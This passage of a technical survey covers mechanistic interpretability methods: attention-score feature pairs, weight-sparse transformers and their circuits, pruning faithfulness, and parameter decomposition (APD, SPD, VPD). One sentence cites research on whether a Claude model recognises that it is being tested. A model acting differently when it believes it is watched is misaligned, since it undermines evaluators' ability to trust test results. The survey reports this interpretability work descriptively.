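In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) add the missing part. Before softmax, a head's attention score is a product of the residual streams at two positions, so it expands into one term for each pair of features:

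score = Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ) + terms for biases and errors

Here aᵢ and bⱼ are the activations of features at the query and key positions, uᵢ and vⱼ are those features' directions, and W combines the head's query and key matrices. The same expansion, over heads instead of features, gave 169 terms in the two-layer model. If 235 features are active at each position, as in the CLT for Haiku, a single score has 55,225 feature pairs. In a 20-token prompt, a head can attend between 210 pairs of positions, so each head has about 11.6 million terms. Researchers sort the terms by size and read the largest.

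Researchers need to know which attention heads to examine. Two transcoder features may lie many layers apart, and the number of routes through attention heads between them grows exponentially with that distance. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by placing sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers. Each edge can then involve several heads in the same layer but never a chain of heads across layers, so its weight is the sum of one contribution from each head.

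The drawback is that the MLPs are no longer linear steps, so their contributions to an edge become local approximations, which may hold only for the prompt being analyzed and may be hard to interpret. Two alternatives, which replace attention layers or their outputs with learned features, would have kept the transcoders, but their errors accumulated from layer to layer until error nodes dominated the graphs.

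The method recovers much of the missing explanation. In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of aunt or uncle" features from these heads' input at "Sally", the model predicted common names for aunts instead. They had to intervene on 3 to 10% of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they held the other heads' attention fixed, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many.

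For the question about the war, the attention heads favour positions with "correct answer" features, and do so more strongly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. Moving these features to another option made the model choose that option. However, the explanation does not cover how the model worked out that 1945 was correct, because error nodes obscured that step.

The original graphs also could not have explained why Haiku says "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" feed both answers, with no difference that would explain the opposite results. The difference is in which heads carry the information. One set attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another when it doesn't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" in what these heads read flipped the answer to "No". The same heads also helped check whether 18 +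 5 = 23.

Several aspects of attention remain unexplained. Softmax makes positions compete, so a head may attend to one word because its scores for the others are low. Researchers still have to look for such cases by hand. Kamath and colleagues also set aside the effect of word order on attention. A head's role on one prompt may not be its usual role. In describing HeadVis, their tool for studying heads, on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers note that heads can behave quite differently on narrow and broad sets of text.

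Researchers have since tried to shorten the list of pairs. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the query-key space into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. A head attends strongly when features of the query and the key line up within one of these parts, so a researcher can describe the head by a handful of shared properties instead of thousands of feature pairs. But there are still exponentially many routes through several heads.

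### Weights that hold for every prompt

A set of connections that held for every prompt would be far more useful than a new graph for each one. CLTs seem to offer this. If a feature s writes to the residual stream and a later feature t reads from it, the strength of their direct connection is the same on every prompt:

V(s,t) = (sum of what s writes at the layers before t) · (what t reads)

Every feature shares the stream with millions of others, so almost every pair has some connection. Turner and colleagues found many of these connections, called interference weights, in a one-layer model, and they are also common in the 18-layer one. When Ameisen and colleagues listed the strongest connections of a feature for saying the name of a game, many led to features with no clear relation to games. In a larger sample, even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant share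 linked features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. Such weights probably have no effect on ordinary text. A graph for one prompt leaves out most interference weights because it includes only the features active on that prompt.

One remedy is to multiply each weight by the average activation of s, with moments counting more when t is more active. For example, a weight of 5 between features that are never active together becomes 0, while a weight of 0.5 becomes 2 if s averages 4 when t is active. This made the list for the game feature much easier to read. But it can rank tiny weights highly when the two features are often active together, and it hides suppression. If s always switches t off, the two are never active together, and a strong negative weight becomes 0. The connection from familiar names to the "can't answer" features is of this type.

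Restricting the analysis to one subject also helps. Ameisen and colleagues kept only features active on at least 10 of the 10,000 addition problems described in the previous section. Most of the remaining connections made sense, and they formed a general version of the circuit for 36 + 59. But even with this restriction, the 18-layer model had 2,931 features for two-digit addition.

The direct weights also leave out everything that passes through attention. A head adds a connection between s and t whose strength depends on where the head attends, which changes with the prompt. A complete set of weights would need an entry for every head and every chain of heads, and an explanation of when each is used. This brings back both the exponential growth in routes and the pairs of features that determine attention.

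Different features can also play the same role on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all of them. Larger CLTs had more specialised features for saying a word. Adding features to reduce errors can therefore make it harder to find a mechanism that applies across prompts.

### The dispute over complete reverse-engineering

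In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that the company's interpretability team had moved from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to problems directly relevant to AI safety. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for those problems and can be tested on current models. Interviewer Robert Wiblin reports that Neel Nanda, a founding figure of the field who works at Google DeepMind, considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability "probably dead" and sees no path to deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking.

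In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) drew on Anthropic's study of whether a Claude model recognises that it is being tested. Simple activation steering, which adds a chosen direction to the model's activations, worked better in that study than more complex methods. Steering does not require explaining how earlier layers produced the direction or how later layers use it, so the difficulties of explaining many layers together matter much less.

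A member of OpenAI's interpretability team defends the older goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. The essay concedes that every current method scores zero on the strictest available tests, and treats this as a reason to work towards stricter tests step by step. It also argues that methods can be valuable even if they take too many resources to use on the largest models. If researchers fully understood a model like GPT-1, they might find recurring patterns that would make GPT-2 easier to explain.

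One commenter on the essay replied that full understanding is unattainable even if a person only has to answer one question at a time. To be certain of an answer, the person must rule out any structure elsewhere in the network that would invalidate it, which requires knowing the whole network. The commenter had once hoped good approximate arguments would be enough, but lost confidence because of self-repair and negative heads. In both, later layers counteract what earlier ones do, so an explanation that stops partway through the network can get the final effect wrong.

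This is a strong reason to avoid certainty, but a weaker reason not to try to understand more of the network. Wang and colleagues found negative and backup heads by tracing a circuit, and Ahmad and colleagues found that much of the apparent repair follows a simple proportional rule. Interactions between layers can therefore be regular enough to include in an explanation. But the evidence comes from a few narrow tasks, and it does not show that a person could keep track of all such interactions in a large model.

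*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues against judging interpretability tools by whether they improve a downstream metric. Steering at one layer can improve such a metric while the rest of the network remains unexplained, and the improvement gives little indication of when steering will stop working.

Another commenter on the essay, a mathematician, asked whether a network might have a good explanation for every small region of its inputs but no single explanation for all of them. Attribution graphs are consistent with that possibility but can't settle it, because problems such as interference and frozen attention could also prevent researchers from joining graphs that do fit together. A third commenter proposed studying very small models, where such questions are easier to answer, by fully explaining one-layer models before moving to two layers and then four.

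## Transformers trained with few nonzero weights

Interactions between layers multiply because almost every part of one layer connects to almost every part of the next. Researchers can instead train a network without most of those connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models in which as few as one weight in a thousand is nonzero. A zero weight transmits no signal, so it can't be one of the interference weights that clutter dense models, whose weights are nearly all nonzero. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls this guarantee the approach's big advantage but adds that it comes at "a terrible cost" in training.

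OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says the aim is for each neuron to have a few dozen connections. With 30 choices at every step, there are 30^8, or about 660 billion, possible routes through eight steps. With 2,048 choices, there are about 3 × 10^26. Sparsity makes the number of routes far smaller, but that number still grows exponentially with depth, so Gao and colleagues looked for the circuit behind one task at a time.

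### Keeping the weights at zero

Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream of 2,048 channels, where a channel is one number in the stream. They learned from Python code. Each training step has two parts:

1. Update every weight in the usual way, including those that are currently zero.
2. In each weight matrix, keep the entries furthest from zero and set the rest to zero.

Training starts with all the weights nonzero, and the share kept nonzero falls steadily over the first half of training. A weight that has been set to zero can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Spreading a concept over many channels takes many nonzero weights, so limiting their number pushes the model to store each concept in a few channels.

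Gao and colleagues also let only a quarter of the activations be nonzero in most parts of the network. *Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) restricts only the number of active MLP neurons, in a five-layer model. Finally, Gao and colleagues add one dense table that links each token directly to the next, so the sparse weights don't have to store common token pairs.

### Pruning and ablation

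Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. They define a circuit in much smaller units than the whole heads of the indirect-object circuit. A node is a single neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. To find a circuit, they

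1. give every node an adjustable number, and switch the node off when that number is below zero;
2. hold each switched-off node at its average activation over the training data;
3. adjust the numbers to reduce the error on the task plus a charge for every node that stays on;
4. keep just enough nodes to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

The resulting circuit is sufficient for the task by construction, since it reaches the target with everything else frozen. To test whether it is also necessary, Gao and colleagues froze only the circuit's nodes and left the rest of the network running, and performance collapsed. They froze nodes at their average values rather than at values from a contrasting prompt, because a contrasting prompt can hide parts of a circuit. For example, if both prompts contain the same variable name, swapping activations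 between them doesn't disturb the nodes that copy the name.

### Closing a string

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. In this task the mark follows a round bracket, and the model reads the bracket and the mark as one token. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. The embedding records a double mark in one residual channel and a single mark in another.
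2. Two neurons in the first MLP convert these into two new channels. The "quote detector" is positive for either mark. The "quote type classifier" is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
3. A head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is a positive constant, so it attends to the opening mark from wherever the string ends.
4. The head copies the classifier's value into a fifth residual channel. A positive value there raises the score of the double closing mark, and a negative value raises that of the single one.

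If both neurons read both embedding channels, four of the nine edges go into the neurons, two come out of them, two go into the head's key and value, and one comes out of the head.

A made-up example shows how little attention the head gives the text inside the string. Suppose the opening mark gets an attention score of 8 and each of 20 other tokens gets 0. Softmax then gives the mark e⁸/(e⁸ + 20), or about 99% of the attention. If the classifier's value is 1 for a double mark, the head writes about 0.99.

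This account covers the MLP and also explains why the head attends where it does, which attribution graphs leave out. It treats the query as a constant, which is slightly inexact. Replacing the query with a constant on all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 for removing the query, so the constant captures more than four fifths of what the query contributes.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses 9 of them. Only some of the circuit's nodes keep the same meaning across all the training text.

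### Counting brackets and tracking variables

Another task is to close a list with one square bracket or, if the list is nested inside another, with two. A head in layer 2 averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far to measure nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then promotes the double bracket only if that average is high enough.

Because the circuit averages over tokens, its signal for nesting depth weakens as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give 0.2 and one gives 0.1, but two among 40 give 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues confirmed this in the full, unpruned model, and the same trick worked on dense models of similar ability. They also made the model close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before it. These are good tests of faithfulness because the circuit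 predicted errors that the full model then made.

In a third task, the model has to track whether a variable called "current" holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token that defines its type. When the name appears again, a later head matches it to that copy and retrieves the type. The two heads compose through the key, as in an induction head.

| Task | Circuit | Edges between its components and the rest of the network |
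|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 12 nodes, 9 edges | 41 |
| Counting brackets | 7 nodes, 4 edges | 283 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 channels in two heads | 100 |

The bracket circuit is larger than it looks, because Gao and colleagues left out attention channels and neurons that mostly amplify its signals, and rescaled two nodes to compensate. The omitted parts have another 1,217 edges. Gao and colleagues think it would be hard to find either of the last two circuits without knowing the task in advance. Each of the three circuits took about a day of a researcher's work, and they chose these tasks because the circuits looked simple.

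### Circuit size and cost

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with a dense one that predicts code equally well. On average across the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. They pruned both models down to neurons and channels, the units that superposition makes hardest to separate in a dense model. The gap might be smaller if the dense model's circuits were built from transcoder features instead.

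Removing more weights from a model of fixed width makes its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The experiments kept the number of layers fixed, so they don't show what happens to circuits as a network gets deeper. Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and a year later Barez and colleagues still described doing so as a challenge.

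Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, in training and in use, as dense models of similar ability. Part of this gap comes from an immature training method and part from the hardware. AI chips are fastest at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on its block-multiplying units and about 60 trillion on everything else. Gao and colleagues conclude that sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. They propose building a series of interpretable models up to the level of GPT-3, then checking whether the patterns they find also appear in larger models.

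### Circuits that the model does not use

Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks. On a third task, the advantage was smaller, and one of the three sparse models had no advantage. But pruning could also produce circuits that didn't match how the model worked.

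In one test, Drori pruned for a nonsense rule that continues "when rita went to the woods," with "when" and the same kind of sentence about Leo with "is". About 30 nodes were enough to follow the rule more than 95% of the time, compared with about 10 for the sensible task of choosing "he" or "she". A necessity test should show that this circuit doesn't explain the full model's behavior, since the full model doesn't follow the rule.

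Other failures are harder to detect. In the full model, one head attended strongly to the name in the sentence. The pruned circuit had no query or key nodes, so that head attended equally to everything and relied on value nodes that were active only on names. Some nodes also changed meaning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names after pruning.

Drori also pruned on sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", which should continue with "him". Every example paired a male name with a female one, so a circuit could choose the pronoun by matching the gender of the first name or by reversing the gender of the second. When both names had the same gender, the full model still gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81%, so it must have used the first name. Yet many of the 77 successful pruning runs found the circuit that uses the second name.

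Normalization may be one cause. With most nodes off, the residual stream is smaller, so the final normalization magnifies what remains, and a few weak contributions can decide the answer. Holding the normalization factors at their original values made circuits much larger and made them generalize better in one model but worse in another, so it isn't a complete fix.

Pruning can also remove nodes that matter if their effects cancel. For example, if two nodes add 5 and −5 to a score, removing both leaves the score unchanged. A commenter who works on splitting up parameters suggested letting an adversary choose which of the omitted nodes to switch off. The adversary could switch off only one of the two, which would change the score by 5 and reveal the problem.

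Drori's circuits may be less faithful than those of Gao and colleagues, because Drori set omitted nodes to zero instead of their average. Using averages gave circuits of about 100 nodes for choosing a pronoun, which Drori thinks may have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues also checked the nodes of their three hand-studied circuits individually. The 16-fold figure is less well supported because it comes from automatic pruning across all the tasks, and Drori recommends measuring it again with a more faithful pruning method. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do much worse on a stricter test, which replaces omitted nodes with values from other text rather than with a fixed average.

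### From task circuits to the whole model

The 20 tasks cover little of what these models do, and OpenAI acknowledges that large parts of their computation "remain uninterpreted". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore examined single weights over the whole range of training text. They removed one weight at a time and had a language model write a short rule describing where the predictions changed. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied. A rule counts as good if this recovers at least three quarters of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers at most a quarter. For one weight, the rule "the current word is 'import' or 'from'" recovered all of the lost performance.

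About 15% of the nonzero MLP weights sampled from one of OpenAI's sparse models had a rule that held up reliably on new text. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model of Drori's, 1.5% for its dense counterpart and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, another dense model. The true share may be higher, because the rules could refer only to nearby tokens. For example, one weight in the string-closing circuit stops the model from closing a string too early. The best rule for this weight scored −0.98 when rules could refer only to the current token, and 0.83 out of 1 when they could refer to tokens up to eight back. But these rules describe only where a weight matters, not what it computes there or how it works with other weights.

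Even complete circuits for simple tasks may not add up to a circuit for a harder one. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained eight-layer models on short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. A simple task is to prove "p and q" from p and q, and a combined task is to prove "(p and q) or r", which uses the same step inside another.

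In the models that improved most on combined tasks, 16 to 34% of the nodes in the circuits for those tasks were in none of the circuits for the simple tasks. When Sheng and Fu removed these extra nodes from a model with 75% of its weights at zero, accuracy on the five combined tasks fell from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94%, while accuracy on the simple tasks stayed above 99%. Merging the simple circuits would therefore leave out nodes that the combined tasks need. But the share of extra nodes was at most about 5% in models with other training histories, and these models were much less sparse than OpenAI's sparsest.

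### Bridges to dense models

To study an existing dense model, Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside it and connect the two with bridges. A bridge sits before each attention block and each MLP. It has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. Training penalises two kinds of error:

- a translated activation that differs from the real one;
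- a change in the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

A four-layer model has eight blocks, so there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to assign the blocks to the two models. Gao and colleagues train only on runs that switch from one model to the other once, and the number of such runs grows in proportion to depth.

The researchers tested bridges on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, they calculated how a quote-type channel in the sparse model's circuit would change if a double quote became a single quote. They used a bridge to translate that change into the dense model's activations and added it there, which made the dense model much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In the second, they changed a channel that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker. These preliminary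 results show that the dense model has a direction with a matching effect on its output, but not that it computes or uses that direction through the same steps as the sparse model.

Without a bridge, there is even less reason to assume that dense and sparse models share circuits. Sheng and Fu grouped connections by layer, component type and role, and compared the ten strongest groups in a dense model and a 75% sparse one. The overlap was 0.163 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.155 for random selection.

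Researchers can also make a dense model sparse after training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as the product of two sparse ones. Each unit between the two reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. When they replaced a single matrix, they matched the accuracy of transcoders with less than 1% of the data, and the resulting circuits had fewer edges.

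They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small. Because small errors in each matrix can accumulate, they then retrained the remaining nonzero values to predict the next token. This retraining did not require the activations to match GPT-2's, so the new model could reach similar predictions through different steps.

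## Splitting a whole network's parameters into mechanisms at once

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) treat the weights of all the layers as one long list of numbers. They split it into lists of the same length, called parameter components, which must add up to the original weights to keep the explanation faithful. A component can include weights from every layer. If a network stores the fact that the sky is blue in neurons scattered over several layers, one component could hold the whole fact, so nobody would have to combine separate explanations of those layers.

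### Three requirements

Their method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), trains the components to meet three requirements, each with its own loss:

1. Faithfulness, which here concerns the weights: the components must sum to the original network. The loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum.
2. Minimality: the network should need as few components as possible on any one input. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for that input, runs a network made of only the top k, and penalises any difference between its output and the original's.
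3. Simplicity: each component should involve few layers and few independent directions within each layer. The loss is Σ|λ|^p, where the λ are the singular values (the strengths of those directions) of the active components, and p is below 1.

A tiny network shows how we can use minimality to choose between decompositions. Suppose its outputs are x + 2y and 3x + 4y, and only one of the inputs x and y is nonzero at a time. We could split the weights by input, with one part producing (x, 3x) and the other (2y, 4y), or by output, with parts producing (x + 2y, 0) and (0, 3x + 4y). Both splits add up to the original weights, and all four parts are equally simple. But when only one input is nonzero, the split by input needs one part and the split by output needs two, so the split by input is better by minimality. If x and y were always nonzero together, both splits would need two parts, and we could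 not use minimality to choose between them. The decomposition therefore depends on the data as well as the weights.

APD is impractical for large networks. Each component has as many parameters as the whole network, so a hundred components take a hundred times the memory. The results also depend heavily on k, which researchers would not know in advance for a real model. Gradients are also often a poor guide to the effect of removing a component.

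### Rank-one pieces and random ablation

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) introduced SPD, a method that needs fewer computing resources. It splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one pieces, each reading one direction and writing one direction. A 768 by 3,072 matrix has about 2.4 million entries, but a rank-one piece takes only 768 + 3,072 = 3,840 numbers to store.

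This more efficient method gives up part of the original idea, because every piece now lies within a single matrix. A mechanism that spans two layers is therefore split into several pieces, which someone must then group.

SPD also replaces the gradients and the fixed k. Small auxiliary networks learn to predict each piece's causal importance g on each input. A value of 1 means that the piece must stay at full strength, and 0 means that weakening or removing it should leave the output unchanged. SPD then multiplies every piece by

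m = g + (1 − g) × r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. If g is 0.6, for example, the piece keeps between 60% and 100% of its strength. The total loss is

faithfulness + β₁ × (output error, all layers masked) + β₂ × (output error, one layer masked at a time) + β₃ × Σ g^p

The last term pushes every importance toward 0, and the output errors push the importances of the pieces the network needs back up. In the tiny network, the split by input has a total importance of 1 on each input, while the split by output has 2.

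Even when SPD masks only one layer, it measures the error at the network's final output, so a piece's importance depends on what all the later layers do with it. In the opening example of the pair (10, 0.1), SPD would give the small second number a high importance because layer two depends on it.

The random masks rule out decompositions that act as lookup tables. Suppose a network has a single weight, computes 2x, and only ever receives the inputs 1 and 3. We could split the weight into a component of 2 for the input 1, another component of 2 for the input 3, and a leftover of −2, which sum to 2. Running only the component assigned to each input gives perfect outputs, but the result is a lookup table, like the one a cross-layer transcoder learned for the Boolean network. If random masks leave the other two components at strengths of 0.9 and 0.2 on the input 1, the weight becomes 2 + 1.8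 − 0.4 = 3.4, and the network outputs 3.4 instead of 2.

### Toy models with known answers

Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD on small networks whose mechanisms they believed they knew, and compared the results with APD's:

| Toy network | SPD | APD |
|---|---|---|
| Five features stored in two dimensions | Found all five at the right size | Found all five, about 10% too small |
| The same, with an extra matrix that copies its input | Found the five features and two pieces for copying | Failed |
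| 100 functions computed by 50 neurons in one layer | Found 100 input mechanisms and one shared output mechanism | Found 100 of each |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons split between two layers | Found 100 mechanisms that span both layers | Found mechanisms that span both layers |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons split among three layers | Found 102 mechanisms that span all three | Struggled beyond two layers |

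In the last three networks, each function is x + ReLU(x) for a different input x. There are fewer neurons than functions, so several neurons compute each function together. In the two-layer network, SPD found a piece in each layer's input matrix for every function, and both pieces mattered when that function's input was present. SPD also split the two output matrices into 50 pieces, but nearly all of these were active together, so Bushnaq and colleagues count them as one mechanism that spans both layers.

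APD recovered the mechanisms imperfectly. In the two-layer network, the pieces made the neurons' contributions slightly too large, for reasons the researchers could not explain. The results for two and three layers also varied with the random starting values. At first, the researchers were unsure whether the output matrix in the one-layer network should count as one mechanism or 100. They now think APD split it wrongly because of a poor choice of k.

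These networks are also an easy test of depth. Computing x + ReLU(x) takes only one nonlinear step, so the layers can divide the work without depending on each other's results. An induction head is a harder test because its second layer uses the first layer's output. Bushnaq and colleagues cite later work that used SPD to identify induction heads in a toy transformer.

### A four-layer language model

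In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues applied an improved method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They jointly decomposed all 24 of its attention and MLP matrices, which hold 28 million of the parameters, but not the token embeddings.

The main change in VPD is an adversary that searches for the most damaging masks, which the decomposition is then trained to withstand. Random masks rarely produce the worst case. Suppose 100 pieces judged unimportant each affect a score, 50 by +0.1 and 50 by −0.1, so their effects cancel. Random masks typically change the score by about 0.3, but removing only the 50 negative pieces raises it by 5.

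A test with an unlimited adversary would be too strict, because superposition leaves many small effects like these in networks that have otherwise been decomposed correctly. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same masks on a whole batch of texts when they evaluate a decomposition, which makes it harder for the adversary to exploit accidental cancellations in any one text.

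VPD also penalises pieces that matter often, because a single rank-one piece can do two unrelated jobs. For a piece that matters on f tokens in a batch, the penalty is proportional to f × log₂(1 + f). This formula gives about 666 for one piece that matters on 100 tokens, but about 567 in total for two pieces that matter on 50 tokens each, so training favours separating the jobs.

The finished decomposition uses about 10,000 pieces, and on average 205 of them matter at each token. The last column of the table gives the share of its original training that the model had completed when its loss matched the decomposition's.

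| Pieces in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant pieces randomly weakened | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The pieces add up to almost exactly the original network, but the few used to explain each token lose a substantial part of what the model learned. When Bushnaq and colleagues replaced only the MLPs, VPD lost less than transcoders with the same number of active parts. That comparison gave VPD an advantage because it trains on the network's final output, while transcoders normally train on each layer's output. When the researchers trained the transcoders on the final output too, VPD no longer did better in every comparison, though it did better on tests that differed from its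 training.

The masked model has limited robustness to an adversary that searches for bad masks. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far its predictions moved from the original model's using KL divergence, which is 0 when the predictions are identical. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80, and 40 after 320, when the predictions were drastically different. The researchers say they don't know how much robustness an explanation needs.

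There is better evidence that VPD avoids lookup tables. VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces even as the number available to it varied from half to four times the usual number. Transcoders used nearly all the extra features they were given, often by splitting broad features into narrower ones.

### Grouping pieces across layers

SPD's authors left grouping to future work, since in their toy models they already knew which pieces belonged together. The VPD paper proposes a general procedure, which starts with each piece in its own group and merges groups when this lowers the cost

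Σ sᵢ × (log₂ k + α × rᵢ)

Here k is the number of groups, sᵢ is how often group i matters, rᵢ is the number of pieces in it, and α is a constant the researcher chooses. Whenever a group matters, a description of the computation has to include its name, which takes log₂ k bits, and its contents. Merging two pieces leaves one fewer group to name when both matter, but adds an unnecessary piece to the description when only one does. With 10,000 groups and α = 10, the procedure would merge two pieces that matter equally often if each matters on more than about 60% of the tokens where the other does.

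One of the resulting groups contains pieces from the attention value matrices of layers 1 and 2 that all respond to opening angle brackets. But the procedure compares pieces only at the same token position, so it may never group the query and key pieces of an induction head, which act at different positions. Two pieces can also matter at the same time because they respond to the same text, even if neither uses the other's output.

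Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully and rarely used the groups in their analyses. In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner kept the decompositions fixed and varied only the measure of whether two pieces belong together. A measure based on which pieces matter together recovered the toy mechanisms better than one based on gradients of the output, contrary to Mayner's prediction. Grouping pieces into mechanisms across the layers of a language model therefore remains unsolved.

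### Circuits through several layers

Bushnaq and colleagues instead used gradients to measure the direct influence of each piece on later ones, then kept only those needed for a particular prediction, again using an adversary. Unlike a transcoder graph, the resulting graph includes pieces of the query and key matrices, so it gives some information about why the model attends where it does. For instance, much of the attention to recent tokens in layer 1 depends on one query piece and one key piece. Each spans several heads, and removing their interaction greatly reduces this attention in all the heads where it had been strong.

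After "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with probability 0.586. The graph for this prediction has 150 pieces, and the two strongest routes to the answer are easy to read:

1. Pieces of the first MLP respond to "princess". Attention in the last layer carries information about gender to the position of "lost", where an output piece promotes "her". Removing that output piece from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".
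2. Pieces of a later MLP respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns.

Without an adversary, the pruning procedure keeps only six pieces, nearly all from these two routes. They give "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model, and they also work after "The lady lost". But when the adversary chooses which omitted pieces to restore, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six pieces produce the answer only while the pieces that would favour other answers are switched off.

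The 150-piece graph is much more robust, with a probability of 0.443 under the same attack. It shares 95 pieces with the corresponding graph for "The prince lost", so part of the explanation carries over between prompts. But Bushnaq and colleagues do not try to explain all 150 pieces, and they call their account of the two routes "far from complete".

A second example shows layers building on one another. In the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with probability 0.547. Layer 1 moves information about the opening bracket to the position of "v". That information helps form a query in layer 2, which matches an opening bracket and retrieves more detail about its type. Removing the relevant layer 1 outputs lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing the relevant layer 2 outputs lowers it to 0.02, and the model then predicts other brackets, such as ")".

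This example is also a good check of the adversarial test. When the researchers removed the layer 1 outputs from the graph and switched off everything outside the graph, the probability stayed near 1, which wrongly suggested that layer 1 was unnecessary. With adversarial masks, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

The graphs show how strongly one piece influences another on a given prompt, but not the function that connects them. Nobody can calculate the model's output from a graph alone, and Bushnaq and colleagues say the network's computation therefore remains unexplained. They have begun to study how pieces interact inside the MLP neurons, and early results suggest the interactions are simpler than they could have been.

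The researchers also edited the model by hand. One piece in the third MLP responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as ":". They changed its output to make the model predict "o" next, which turns emoticons into surprised faces. The edit worked, but a conventional adjustment trained on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects. They had also chosen this task because a few pieces seemed to handle it almost exclusively.

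### Scaling to larger models

When Bushnaq and colleagues announced VPD, they called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) present evidence against this in *Weights Read and Write Features*. They applied VPD to one matrix in each of three larger models, then asked a language model to pick the odd one out of five pieces of text, four that activated the same component and one that did not. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

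| Model | VPD | Cao and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 68% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 20% | 62% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 22% | 57% |

Cao and colleagues argue that VPD learns poorly in deep models because its training signal has to travel back from the final output through all the later layers. Their own method, ASPD, trains the pieces of each matrix to reproduce that matrix's output, and links each piece to a feature in the model's activations. Adding this local training signal to VPD raised its scores only slightly, to 25% on Gemma and 24% on Qwen, so the distance the signal travels can't be the whole explanation.

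The comparison may understate what VPD can do, because it used 2 billion training tokens per matrix, while the original VPD run used about 13 billion, and because VPD needs careful tuning for each new model. It is still the most direct evidence so far about VPD on larger models, and it does not support the claim that VPD is ready for them.

ASPD also drops much of what distinguished parameter decomposition, since it does not require the pieces to sum to the original weights or to withstand arbitrary combinations of ablations. Its main loss is the squared error at a single matrix, so it shares the weakness of layer-by-layer explanations.

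Cao and colleagues decomposed all 72 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small into about 442,000 pieces and linked pieces across layers. They scored each link by how strongly the two pieces are active together and how closely the direction one writes matches the direction the other reads. In the circuit for indirect objects, these scores linked pieces of a duplicate token head and an induction head to pieces of an S-inhibition head. Removing one query piece and one key piece from the S-inhibition head greatly weakened its usual attention pattern. Cao and colleagues already knew the roles of these heads, so this does not show that the method would find an unfamiliar circuit. Some pieces were also too general. One responded to any token after a name, whereas the circuit needs the token after a particular name.

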